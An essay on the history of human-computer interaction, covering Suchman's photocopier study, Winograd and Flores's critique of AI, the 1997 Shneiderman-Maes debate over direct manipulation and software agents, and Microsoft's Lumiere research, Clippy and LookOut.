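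She divided each transcript into four columns. The first recorded what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, such as talking, pointing and looking around. The second recorded the few actions it could detect, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. The third showed what the machine displayed or did in response, and the fourth gave the designer's reason for that response. By comparing the outer columns with the inner ones, she could find exactly when the users' understanding of the job began to differ from the designer's plan for it.

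The system chose its instructions by working backwards from the last step of the job, the message thanking the user, and checking what each step required. If the copies did not exist yet, it went back to the printing step, and if printing had not begun, to the instruction to press Start. That step required a document in the feeder, so if there was none, the system asked the user to load the originals. This saved people from reading instructions for things they had already done.

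### One breakdown

Two people wanted four copies of an unbound three-page document. On older copiers, users placed pages on the glass one at a time, but the copier they were using had a feeder that took the whole stack.

| Users' actions the machine could not detect | Actions it could detect | What the machine displayed or did | The designer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| | One page goes into the feeder | Instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
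| They look for the Start button and find it on the display | They press Start | It makes four copies, then asks for the originals to be removed | The job is finished |
| One asks whether it made four copies of the first page | She takes the page out | Instruction to remove the copies | The feeder is empty |
| She holds the second page over the feeder and asks if the display says to put it in yet | The second page goes in | Instruction to remove the originals | A document is in the feeder |

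She read the last instruction, said she had removed the original and put in the second one, and waited. The program could not continue until the feeder was empty. She thought she had started the second of three rounds, but the plan had only one job, which was nearly over.

The program recorded only whether a document was in the feeder. One page met that condition as well as three did, so the users took each new instruction as confirmation that they were doing the right thing. Any bystander who heard the question about the first page would have known what was wrong. Suchman calls this a garden path because the users' mistake goes unnoticed until they can no longer trace its source.

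The opposite also happened. Another pair wanted five copies of a bound document, and the machine had to make a single master copy first. When only one copy came out, they decided that something had gone wrong and stopped, although they had done everything right. The display kept showing the next step without explaining why there was only one copy.

A page counter might have solved the first problem. Suchman accepted that one could easily imagine a test for this case, but she expected other cases to be harder to test for. A clearer instruction might not have helped. The display had told users to load all their pages, but these two apparently did not read it because they thought they knew how copiers worked.

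Suchman's study shows how misunderstandings arise but not how often, and it does not compare the expert system with a printed manual. She reports that the system often succeeded in answering users' questions about how, where and why to do something. Once, a user began to ask where a part was just as the display changed to a picture of it. The change looked like an answer, but it only happened to coincide with an internal setting-up process.

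She connected such moments with an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Students asked a counsellor in another room about their personal problems, and the counsellor could answer only yes or no. The answers were random, but the students found sensible advice in them, and when two answers conflicted they assumed that the counsellor had changed his mind or had some deeper purpose. Suchman thought Joseph Weizenbaum's DOCTOR, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, succeeded for the same reason, because people worked hard to make sense of its replies and then credited the program with the meaning they had found.

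### Plans as maps

Suchman's broader criticism was of the idea, common in AI, that people act by carrying out plans. She opened by comparing two navigators. A European draws a course on a chart, tries to stay on it, and changes the plan before responding to anything unexpected. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets out with only a destination in mind and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to his destination at any time but can't describe his course. Suchman argued that people always act more like the navigator from Truk, even when they have a plan.

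Suchman compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller can see it. A plan to photocopy a report likewise leaves out how to hold the pages or what to do if a latch sticks, because the person will deal with these things when they come up. AI researchers regarded this vagueness as a fault and tried to fill in the detail, but Suchman thought it made plans useful. A program that works only from a plan lacks the information a person gets from the situation, and the copier's sensors supplied very little of it.

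In *On rereading* (2013), Paul Duguid, who knew the work well, calls the 1987 book version a landmark among principled challenges to strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer would really think.

The best-known defence came in 1993, when Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon published "Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation" in *Cognitive Science*. They treated Suchman, Winograd and several robot builders as one school, which they took to believe that planning and internal representation hardly matter in everyday life. They defined a symbol as any pattern that stands for something, and held that a system that works with symbols can take in new information and change course. They argued that the robots their opponents admired also used symbols, and cited thirty-five years of programs that had simulated human thinking. On this view, the copier failed because it had too few sensors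 and too poor a model of its users.

Suchman replied in the same journal that year. Her 1985 report had already dealt with one of the charges, because she never claimed in it that people act without plans. She argued that a plan does not determine what people do, and that cognitive scientists had not explained how people fit a plan to the situation in front of them. Calling every internal pattern a symbol doesn't explain that either. But Vera and Simon had a point about the copier. The videotapes show that this program had no access to what the users said and where they looked, not that a symbolic program could never have understood them. Microphones and cameras can now supply much of what Suchman put in her first column, so part of the limit she called fundamental was a limit of 1980s equipment. The other part is working out what a half-finished question means to the person asking it, and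 recording equipment alone can't do that.

### Why Winograd left AI

Winograd had more to lose than Suchman by criticising AI. Between 1968 and 1970, as a student at MIT, he wrote SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table of coloured blocks, pyramids and boxes in typed English. A user could tell it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" in the box, and the program worked out which block "it" meant. If somebody asked for "the pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it did not know which one. It combined a grammar, word meanings and a problem solver, and could use each to help the others. Donald Norman recalled in a discussion that the journal *Cognitive Psychology* gave Winograd's thesis on the program an entire issue in 1972 (Northwestern HCI+D Center, 2020).

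SHRDLU could do this because its world contained so little. In *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (strategy+business, 2017), Ben Shneiderman says the program gave an illusion of broader abilities, as demonstrations often do, and Winograd accepts the criticism. Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert had hoped to cover the real world by adding more such "micro worlds". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this would fail, because understanding even a children's story requires a background of common sense that nobody knew how to write down. In the 1970s Winograd worked at PARC on KRL, a language for representing knowledge, but the project went badly, partly because the computers weren't powerful enough.

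In 1976 Winograd met Fernando Flores, a former minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile. After the 1973 coup Flores spent three years in prison, where he read philosophy. Amnesty International helped to free him, and two Stanford computer scientists found him the job that the Chilean authorities required for his release. Winograd learned that Flores was in his own department only when a Chilean scientist told him at a conference. Flores gave him a book on the philosophy of science, and their conversations about it grew into a paper and eventually a book. They also went to informal lunches at Berkeley with Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle.

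Winograd told Vendelø that his language work had always had two aims, to understand human language and to make computers easier to use. He came to see that the second aim was not the same as making computers speak English. For about five years he had no name for what he was doing. He chose HCI partly because graduate students in a computer science department could not make a career of philosophical reflection and needed something concrete to design. He brought a good deal from AI with him, and said that studies of how people think could help designers fit computers to people rather than make computers imitate them.

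### Breakdowns and commitments

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Winograd and Flores concluded that "one cannot construct machines that either exhibit or successfully model intelligent behavior".

The first was breakdown, which they took from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. A carpenter who is hammering notices the hammer, and its weight and grip, only when it slips or breaks. Similarly, a writer thinks about the sentence and not the word processor until the cursor disappears. Winograd and Flores argued that people deal with the world mostly without representing it to themselves, and that objects and their properties stand out only when something goes wrong. A programmer, by contrast, has to decide in advance which objects, properties and problems exist. The program then can't take account of anything else, just as the copier's program couldn't take account of the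 two pages still on the table. Winograd and Flores advised designers to anticipate likely breakdowns and give people ways to recover from them.

The second was commitment. Searle and J. L. Austin argued that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I'll send you the report by Friday" takes on an obligation, and others can hold her to it. Winograd and Flores held that language works mainly through such commitments, and that a computer cannot make them. It can only pass on the commitments of the people who built it and use it. So if a hospital follows an expert system's advice, a person is responsible for the result, and calling the program an expert makes it harder to see who.

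These arguments worked well against expert systems, which did fail in cases their builders had not foreseen. But the failure of programs with hand-written representations does not by itself show that every program must fail. Winograd himself told Vendelø in 2000 that thinking was purely a mechanical process, but that it did not work by activating computer-like symbols.

### The Coordinator

Winograd took a year's leave to help Flores start a company, Action Technologies, which in 1986 released The Coordinator, an electronic mail program for offices based on these ideas. The sender had to say what kind of act each message was, such as a request or an offer. A request began a "conversation for action", and the recipient could promise to do the work, decline, or propose something else. If the recipient promised, the conversation stayed open until he reported that he had finished and the sender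 agreed. The program kept track of open promises and their dates. It did not have to understand the messages, because the users had classified them.

The Coordinator worked in almost the opposite way to an expert system, since it recorded commitments and left all the interpreting to people. Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, called the idea of structuring communication between people "a real eye-opener", and it influenced later office software such as Lotus Notes.

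Many users disliked the Coordinator's labels. Christine Bullen and John Bennett, who studied office groupware around 1990, found that people often ignored the categories and used the Coordinator as ordinary electronic mail. In a 1993 conference paper, "Do Categories Have Politics?", Suchman argued that a fixed set of categories for what people say is a means of discipline, because it makes their promises visible to managers and makes them describe their work in someone else's terms. An employee might have good reasons to answer a request vaguely, and the Coordinator did not allow for this.

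Winograd answered that organisations cannot coordinate large numbers of people without some explicit structure, and that what matters is whether the people who use the categories help choose them. He was right that a company with thousands of staff needs to know who has agreed to do what. But Suchman's criticism uses an idea from his own book. A list of message types is also an advance decision about what can happen in an office, and it serves its users as poorly in unexpected cases as the copier's plan did.

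### Winograd on language models

Suchman and Winograd discussed AI in public at Stanford on 10 October 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Generative Frictions* (2025), their old dispute over the Coordinator's approach and the founding of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility framed the conversation. Both had helped set up the group in the early 1980s out of concern about computers and nuclear war.

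Three weeks later, Winograd (2025) set out his own view in *What's up with AI*, slides for a talk at the Topos Institute. He lists ten words that people use to separate humans from computers, such as consciousness, understanding and autonomy, and adds an eleventh, care. He thinks talk of AI as saviour or apocalypse distracts from present problems, including lost trust in information, chatbots replacing human company, and people handing over responsibility to machines. He also thinks it naive to align AI with a general list of human values, since people cannot state once and for all what matters to them. This resembles Suchman's argument about plans.

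He repeated the main point at Stanford on 20 February 2026. According to the abstract, reproduced by Jellinek (2026) in *HCI Seminar 2/20, Terry Winograd, Stanford, What's up with AI?*, language models have "no real understanding or intention" but often give the illusion of both, though they can still be useful if people always supply the care. In a 2025 lecture at Berkeley, he made this point by quoting the philosopher John Haugeland: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" (quoted in the newsletter Sendfull).

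Language models have no hand-written rules, so the book's case against such rules does not apply to them directly. Winograd partly foresaw this, telling Vendelø in 2000 that AI would progress through heavy computation and statistics, which nobody had mentioned in the MIT laboratory when he was a student. But he did not expect machines to seem to think like people, and to many users they now do. His objection has moved from what computers can do to what they care about. A test like the copier one can no longer settle it, because a program might answer every question a user asks without caring whether the copies came out.

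## The debate over direct manipulation and software agents, 1982 to 1997

In the early 1980s most people put up with their computers or disliked them, but a few programs had enthusiasts who liked showing them off to beginners. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, talked to these people and tried to work out what their favourite programs had in common. His answer was direct manipulation. He was already using the term in a 1981 abstract, and he defined it in *The future of interactive systems and the emergence of direct manipulation* (Shneiderman, 1982). An interface of this kind has three properties:

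- It shows the object of interest continuously.
- The user acts on the object physically or presses labelled buttons, and does not have to type commands with a complex syntax.
- Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and the user sees its effect on the object at once.

Shneiderman's favourite example in *Direct Manipulation* (1983) was driving a car. A driver turns the wheel left, sees the view change and adjusts. Shneiderman asked readers to imagine instead typing LEFT 30 DEGREES, and then a second command to find out where the car was. Many office programs worked this way, but when a user changed a figure in VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet, every total that depended on it changed on the screen.

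Shneiderman claimed that beginners could learn direct manipulation programs from a short demonstration, that experts could work very fast with them, and that users would rarely need error messages. He also acknowledged that an icon can take as long to learn as a word, that a picture can mislead people about what the program allows, and that experienced users would rather see fifty document names than ten icons. Jakob Nielsen, a usability researcher, disputed the claim about error messages in *A Layered Interaction Analysis of Direct Manipulation*. Macintosh users very often saw "An Application could not be found for this Document", which did not tell them what to do next. Nielsen had watched someone with a year's experience of the Macintosh struggle with that message.

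### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Shneiderman's list describes these interfaces but doesn't explain why they feel easy. Donald Norman and two colleagues at San Diego proposed an explanation in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985). They described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution is the gap between what the user wants to do and the actions the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the machine displays and what the user needs to know to judge whether an action worked. An interface feels direct when crossing these gulfs takes little mental effort.

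Suppose an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising. If the only gauge shows the current level, he has to read it, wait, read it again and work out the difference. A display of the rate saves him that work. The level gauge gives him all the information he needs, but in a form that leaves a wide gulf of evaluation.

Practice can hide the gulf between an intention and the command that carries it out. An expert user of the text editor vi told Hutchins and colleagues that he only had to think "delete that word" and his fingers typed "dw", and asked how anything could be more direct. They answered that the command was as far from the intention as ever, and that he had learned to cross the gulf without noticing. Card, Moran and Newell had built their models on practised users like him.

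The San Diego group also compared two ways of thinking about an interface. In one, the user holds a conversation with an intermediary, describing what should happen somewhere out of sight. In the other, which includes direct manipulation, the screen is a small world in which the user acts. The group thought conversation was still better for some tasks, such as making the same change to hundreds of files, which a user can describe once in a script. Pointing also works badly for referring to a whole class of things, or for actions that need great precision. The group expected direct manipulation to replace many existing interfaces but not programming languages.

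Alan Kay, who had helped to develop overlapping windows at PARC, wrote in *User Interface* (Kay, 1989) that personal computing had concentrated on people's communication with themselves and their tools. He thought it should now include colleagues and agents, which are programs that act as a guide, coach or secretary. Parry, in *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*, summarises the essay's contrast between tools, which people manipulate, and agents, which they manage. People want to know how efficiently they can use a tool, but with an agent they want to know whether they can trust it to do what they asked.

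### Shneiderman's case in 1997

By 1997 there were enough working agents to debate their use, and Shneiderman did so twice that year with Pattie Maes, who ran the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory and had earlier worked in MIT's AI laboratory. The first debate was in January at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference. The second was in March at CHI in Atlanta, where Jim Miller of Apple was to referee, according to CHI 97 (1997). *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains a transcript that follows the January debate and a side note about the March one.

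Shneiderman wanted users to understand what they see, predict what the system will do and feel in control, so that they will take responsibility for their actions. His main example was FilmFinder, a program from his laboratory. It shows 1,500 films as dots, coloured by type of film and arranged from left to right by year and from bottom to top by popularity in video rentals. Someone who wants a recent, popular and fairly short drama drags a slider to limit the length, presses a button to keep only the dramas, and zooms in on the upper right. The dots change within a tenth of a second of each action. When fewer than 25 films remain, their titles appear, and clicking on one brings up a description and the cast.

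He then showed a commercial version of the same software with records of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland. It plotted each person's age against the number of days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. The limit was 25 days, and many more cases had exceeded it than the agency expected. The display also had lines of yellow dots, which the researchers first took for a bug. By clicking on the dots, they found that police in one county had brought in all these young people on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman argued that nobody could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that a person can spot at a glance.

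His paper for the January conference, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, continues the argument against agents. If a program adapts itself in a surprising way, users must stop to find out what changed, and they may worry about what it will do next. The program could ask first, but the question would also interrupt them. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft later tried to calculate this trade-off. Shneiderman gave some credit to Eager, a program by Allen Cypher that monitored people working in Apple's HyperCard. When it detected the same sequence of actions twice, a small smiling cat appeared and offered to finish the job. A test with seven people on two tasks went well, but extending the approach to other tasks had proved difficult. Shneiderman preferred to give people visual tools for recording and repeating their own actions.

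### Maes's case

Maes defined software agents by four differences from ordinary software. They hold information about the user's habits and interests, can act without a command from the user, keep running while the user does other things, and adapt as the user's interests change.

Pattie Maes gave three reasons why people would need agents. First, a typical computer twenty years earlier had one user, and every file was where that user had put it. Now people were starting to use computers to reach the web, which had no overall structure and changed all the time. Second, the typical user had changed from a trained professional to someone who could not program a video recorder. Third, people had more and more to keep track of, and she argued that anyone with too much work eventually has to delegate.

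Letizia, built by Henry Lieberman, helped people browse the web. It recorded the pages someone visited and extracted the keywords those pages had in common. It then followed links from the current page to a certain depth, looking for pages on the same subjects. If a keen scuba diver opened an entertainment site, Letizia could point out a link that led to pages about diving in Florida.

Firefly recommended films and music. It grew out of a 1994 music service first called Ringo, according to Hidden Heroes' *Intelligent Agent. How Pattie Maes almost invented social media*. It used collaborative filtering, in which users rate things they know and the program recommends what people with similar ratings liked. Maes told Edge that someone choosing a restaurant wants advice from people with similar tastes, which is more useful than an average of everyone's opinions. Firefly's developers did not have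 to write down what makes a film good, as the builders of an expert system would have. Maes pointed out that most of the commercially successful agents relied on machine learning or on instructions from their users rather than on the knowledge representation of traditional AI.

Kasbah was a marketplace where agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A student selling a U2 album could tell an agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, sell within two months, and hardly lower the price until near the deadline. The agent then negotiated with buyers or their agents. Maes's group tested Kasbah with 200 people and prepared to offer it to all 15,000 at MIT.

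Maes rejected the objection that better interfaces would make agents unnecessary, saying that she would not want to repair her car's engine even with a perfect interface for doing it. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, had argued that agents make people stupid. Maes accepted that she would never learn about cars, but said this did not matter as long as she could call a mechanic. That is reasonable for a driver, but it would not have reassured Bainbridge, who wrote about the plant operators others relied on when the automatic system failed.

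### What each conceded

Maes said in her opening speech that agents "are not an alternative for direct manipulation". An agent uses a program much as a person does, so the person still needs a good interface to that program, for example to look up a film the agent has not suggested. She also said that for an agent to succeed, users must understand what it does and what its limits are, and must be able to hand over tasks without feeling out of control. She said agent researchers had learned the hard way to pay attention to the interface. Shneiderman was delighted and told the audience he preferred this "new" Pattie Maes to the one who had written about agents as living characters on the screen. She replied that he was quoting separate work on animated characters.

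Despite this concession, Maes still wrote in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), the printed position statements for the March debate, that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". She probably meant that it would no longer be the only style of interaction, since she also suggested adding an agent to FilmFinder that would learn a person's tastes and highlight part of the display.

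Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point. He still wanted the interface to be predictable, but he accepted that programs could use adaptive algorithms "below the table". For example, the computer decides how to fit a saved file onto the disk, but the user still finds it in the expected place. The concession was small, because his conference paper had already made the same argument about car engines, which adjust to temperature and air pressure while the ignition key works as it always has. He also praised Firefly and expected collaborative filtering to become important in many fields.

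The comparison with disks and engines does not quite fit Firefly, though. Users never see the effect of a change in disk storage, except perhaps in speed, but when Firefly adapts, it recommends different films, and users cannot easily predict which. Shneiderman had accepted some unpredictability in the results as long as the buttons stayed the same.

### Which disagreements were real

Some of the argument was about the word "agent". Shneiderman said he had searched the Firefly website for agents and found only a pleasant direct manipulation interface and the information that the company had once been called Agents, Inc. Maes replied that the agent was there but invisible. They did not disagree about what the program did. Thomas Erickson clears up much of this in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered* by separating two meanings of the word. It can refer to what a program can do, such as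 adapting and taking the initiative, or to how it presents itself, as something like a person. Firefly was an agent only in the first sense.

At the March debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's own autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was photographing the event with it, and almost all his pictures were blurred because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre and he had not known to aim it at the speakers. Shneiderman took this as evidence that people need some knowledge to use agents well. He blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat as its user, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving too little feedback.

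Shneiderman and Maes disagreed about human-like interfaces. Shneiderman opposed them in principle because he thought they mislead designers, make users anxious and deprive them of the satisfaction of doing the job themselves. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far had no face, but she told Edge that designers should decide case by case. She also based her argument on delegation between people, comparing agents to travel agents, assistants and students. Shneiderman did not think dealings between people were a good model for interfaces.

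Shneiderman and Maes also disagreed about responsibility. Shneiderman said that describing agents as intelligent and autonomous encouraged people to blame computers for the failures of programmers and operators. He complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic. Maes thought people should take responsibility for their agents, and she did not see why agents raised a different problem from other software. Yet in 1995 she had expected people to ask who was responsible when an agent bought something they did not want, according to an interview Rogers quotes in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*

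Maes's answer works well for Kasbah, where the seller set the lowest price and the deadline and could foresee the worst outcome. It works less well for an agent that adapts to what it learns about its user, especially if mistakes could do serious harm. Maes avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks in which mistakes did little harm. When someone asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said she had not worked on such applications because it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. Shneiderman referred to Sheridan's work on supervisory control and said that in an emergency people can do only what they have rehearsed.

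Maes thought she and Shneiderman disagreed mainly because they worked on different problems. In her view, his users were professionals with well-organised data, while hers might use the web for a couple of hours a week and had to find things in a disorderly collection that nobody could display on a screen. She was right about the data, since FilmFinder needs a year, a length and a popularity figure for every film, and most web pages had nothing comparable. Her description of his users was less convincing, because FilmFinder helped people choose a film to rent, which is not a professional task.

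Neither speaker presented a comparative experiment in the debate, though a few would have helped. Shneiderman ended by pleading with the audience to study real users doing real tasks. In his paper, he reports that people found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar program for house hunters than with queries in ordinary language. This is evidence against conversational search as it was then, but it is not relevant to Letizia or Firefly, which people did not have to query.

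### What they expected to happen

An audience member said that speech recognition had become practical and that people inevitably treat a talking computer like a person. Shneiderman replied that he had heard promises about speech for 25 years. He argued that speaking takes up short-term memory that people need for the task itself, whereas they can keep thinking while they point at something. Maes largely agreed and added that speech systems often failed to understand her accent.

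Shneiderman also noted that several commercial programs for typing questions in English had disappeared, among them Intellect, and that Microsoft's Bob, which presented cartoon characters as helpers, had failed. He made these forecasts:

- Speech will not become a generally usable way to operate computers. It will remain useful for disabled people and for those whose hands or eyes are busy or who are moving about.
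- Human-like and "social" interfaces are not the future of computing.
- The future lies in visual displays with thousands of selectable items, and in tools that let people automate tasks by demonstrating them on the screen.
- If agents succeed, they may do so as hidden processes beneath a direct manipulation interface.

Maes made hers in the debates and in remarks from 1995 that Elon University has collected:

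- Better interfaces alone will not let people cope with the online world, so they will have to delegate to agents.
- Within a year of the debate, the web browser will be close to being the only interface people use.
- Almost anyone will have the kind of support staff that only a privileged few have now, and this will bring about a social revolution.
- Agents will always make mistakes.

According to Parry, Kay predicted in 1989 that agents would spread quickly where people could easily undo a mistake, and slowly where they could not.

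Most of these forecasts could come true together. They conflict most clearly over how people will tell computers what they want. Shneiderman doubted that a program could work out a user's intentions or act well on a vaguely stated goal, and he expected people to do better by choosing visible actions from a display. Maes expected people to give an agent the goal and let it find the actions. Neither could settle the question with the programs of 1997, but language models would later make it possible to test both views.

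## Deciding when software should act: Lumiere, Clippy and mixed initiative, 1993 to 2007

In January 1997, the month of Shneiderman and Maes's first debate, Microsoft released Office 97 with a cartoon paperclip that offered people help as they worked. Microsoft named it Clippit, but it became known as Clippy. It was the default character of the Office Assistant, a feature that grew partly out of Lumiere, a project Microsoft's research division had started in 1993. The Lumiere researchers wanted software to estimate what a user was trying to do and to offer help only when the user was likely to welcome it.

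### Hidden experts

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), first presented at a conference in 1998, describes how the researchers first tested whether a human expert could work out what a user was trying to do. They gave people of varying skill a set of tasks in Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program, and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and sometimes make suggestions. In fact, experts in another room watched a copy of each user's screen and typed the suggestions, which appeared on a second monitor. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study, because a hidden person plays the part of the machine. The experts did not know which tasks the users had, so they had to guess from the mouse and keyboard activity, as a program would.

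The experts managed it, but they were usually unsure what a user wanted, and sometimes they understood only after a period of confusion. Wrong advice caused problems because users read the suggestions carefully and often tried whatever feature the expert had mentioned. The expert then took the user's work with that feature as a sign that the guess had been right, and sent more advice of the same kind. Users in Suchman's photocopier study had made the same mistake when they misread the machine's instructions as proof that they were on the right track. With practice the experts offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps, and phrased it as "if you are trying to do this, then...".

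The researchers also used the studies to identify signs that someone may need help, such as opening one menu after another, pausing suddenly, undoing an action, closing a dialog box without using it, and taking more steps than a task required.

### Estimating the need for help

A person who pauses may be stuck or may be answering the phone. The Lumiere researchers handled this uncertainty with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join uncertain quantities and numbers specify how strongly each one affects the next. In one part of the network, the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether the user wants help. Wanting help makes a pause and a search through the menus more likely, and a distraction also makes a pause more likely. Experts supplied the numbers, and the program worked backwards from the actions it could detect to the probability that the user wanted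 help.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user wants help at 100 moments out of 1,000. She pauses at 60 of those 100 and at 180 of the other 900. When the program detects a pause, the probability that she wants help is therefore 60 out of 240, or 25 per cent. Suppose she also searches through several menus half the time when she wants help and a tenth of the time when she doesn't, whether or not she pauses. Both signs then occur at 30 moments when she wants help and 18 when she doesn't, so the probability rises to 30 out of 48, or about 63 per cent. Evidence that something had distracted her would lower it again.

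Excel did not report behavior like "searching through the menus", so its developers made a special version that recorded individual events, such as opening a menu or selecting a chart. The researchers wrote a small language for combining these events into patterns with names like "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". The experts also estimated how quickly an action became weaker evidence as the user did other things.

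The prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem in Excel. It ranked them by probability, using the user's actions and the words of any question the user typed. It also recorded which tasks each user had mastered. When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with the most likely advice. The user could raise or lower the threshold with a "volume control" in the window. If the user ignored the window, it disappeared with a short apology, and the prototype did not offer help again until the most likely topics had changed.

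The paper describes this design in detail but gives no figures on how often the prototype guessed correctly or whether people worked better with it.

### What the Office Assistant kept and dropped

Office 97 included only part of this design.

| | Lumiere prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of user goals in each program, in less depth |
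| User's actions | Patterns over time | A few recent, simple actions |
| User's skill | A stored record | Not considered |
| Typed questions | Combined with the user's actions | Analysed separately |
| Unrequested help | When the probability passed the user's threshold | When a simple rule applied |
| Appearance | A small window that went away by itself | An animated character |

The Bayesian methods remained in the help that people asked for. Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, a 2005 blog post by Steven Sinofsky of the Office team, gives the example of someone who clicks Print, cancels, and clicks Print again. If that person then clicked on the Assistant, it would suggest help with printing. People could also type questions in their own words. Someone who asked how to send Christmas cards to all her contacts would learn about mail merge, even if she didn't know the feature's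 name.

For unrequested help, Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project*, a web page about the research, the Office team instead used a fairly simple set of rules to bring up the character with tips. His group was worried when it heard of the plan, because it expected the tips to distract people. The group had hoped that a later version would use the Bayesian method to decide when to appear, and would use windows that users did not have to dismiss.

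Sinofsky remembers this differently in a later chapter of Hardcore Software. He writes that the AI approach to timing "proved inadequate at the time", because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions at any moment. When a Lumiere researcher later told an interviewer that Office had used too little of the technology, Sinofsky was hurt, because "it was as much their work as our work".

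But Sinofsky's own example supports Horvitz. He says the real mistake was the prompt that appeared when someone started a document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return. The Assistant then said the user seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. A prompt that always follows the same few keystrokes is a fixed rule that ignores the user's skill and recent behaviour. This doesn't show that Lumiere's method would have succeeded with millions of people, and even its human experts had found the same job hard.

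### Why people disliked Clippy

Clippy's letter prompt was usually right about what the user was doing. But most people who type "Dear" already know how to write a letter, and anyone who accepted the offer got a complicated series of options that mostly went unused. Horvitz and his colleagues had separated a user's goals (the tasks at hand) from needs (information or actions that would make those tasks easier). The letter rule detected a goal and triggered an offer of help without checking for a need.

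Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, interviewed Word users and ran an experiment for a thesis on the Assistant. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, he too considered the letter prompt the Assistant's main fault, and he concluded that agents should leave people feeling in control and follow human etiquette. But he found that some users thought Clippy was helpful or entertaining. The abstract of his thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, adds that people's reactions depended on what they or the software called the agent, whether it appeared as a character, and whether it told jokes.

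Swartz also found that users were confused about what the Assistant did. Passages quoted in Nova's *About why people hate Clippy* (2009) show that beginners were unsure of its purpose, although it existed mainly for them. Experienced users blamed it for things it had not done, such as automatic formatting. They were so used to controlling Word that they attributed anything Word did by itself to the paperclip. The character also delivered ordinary Office messages, such as asking whether to save a file, which encouraged this mistake.

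*A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, from the computing historians' group SIGCIS, reports that even new users found the Assistant obnoxious after it had made the same suggestion several times. It cites Microsoft engineer Chris Pratley's remark that the Assistant was optimised for first-time use.

This may explain why Microsoft's testing did not prevent the failure. Sinofsky recalls that the team did its most intensive usability research on any feature up to then, in several countries, and that the character drew praise more often than people would now believe. Test volunteers meet the character for the first time and expect to try it, while ordinary users may see it every time they write a letter for a year.

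In *Be Quiet?* (2003), Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko tested whether people simply object to help they have not asked for. They had 49 students make 25 changes to a document in an unfamiliar text editor. One group had a printed list of commands. The others had an on-screen talking face controlled by a hidden experimenter. For some students the face only answered questions, and for the rest it also made suggestions, for example when they moved the cursor one character at a time instead of jumping to the start of the sentence. It suggested each command at most once, and never one the student had already used.

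All the students whose assistant had a talking face knew Clippy, and their opinions of it were "decidedly negative". Yet 12 of the 15 students who received suggestions liked them. Only four of the 18 whose assistant just answered questions liked the idea of suggestions. The experiment suggests that the problem with Clippy was its timing and relevance. But unrequested help did not make the students faster. The groups averaged between 805 and 874 seconds, with no significant difference between them. Each student used the assistant for only about a quarter of an hour, which is too short to show whether the suggestions would become annoying.

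Microsoft (2001) announced on 11 April that the Assistant would be off by default in Office XP, due on 31 May. A product manager explained that Office had become so easy to use that Clippy was no longer necessary or useful. The announcement was a publicity release that joked about the paperclip losing its job, so it is poor evidence of the company's reasons. Users could still turn the Assistant on until Microsoft removed it in Office 2007, according to BGR's *What Happened To Clippy?* Sinofsky later concluded that the main obstacle had been people's fear that one wrong command would destroy hours of work, rather than Office's complexity. He found that children who grew up with computers did not have this fear.

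### LookOut

Horvitz's 1999 CHI paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, begins with the dispute between supporters of direct manipulation and supporters of agents. He thought researchers should combine the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative design, the user and the software can each start, take over or hand back parts of a task.

His example was LookOut, a program that worked with Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on the result, it did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead. When it went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. It worked out "tomorrow" from the date of the message and used "grab lunch" to estimate the hour.

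Horvitz lists twelve principles, several of which address complaints about Clippy. Software should do less when it is uncertain, so if LookOut could not identify a day, it showed the whole week and left the choice to the user. A wrong guess should do little harm. Even a mistaken appointment left the user near the right place in the calendar, and anyone who did not want help could close the message or say "go away". Users should also be able to start the service themselves, so LookOut always kept an icon on the screen for them to click.

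Timing was another principle. Horvitz measured how long several people looked at a message before turning to their calendar. The time increased with the length of the message and then levelled off, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly.

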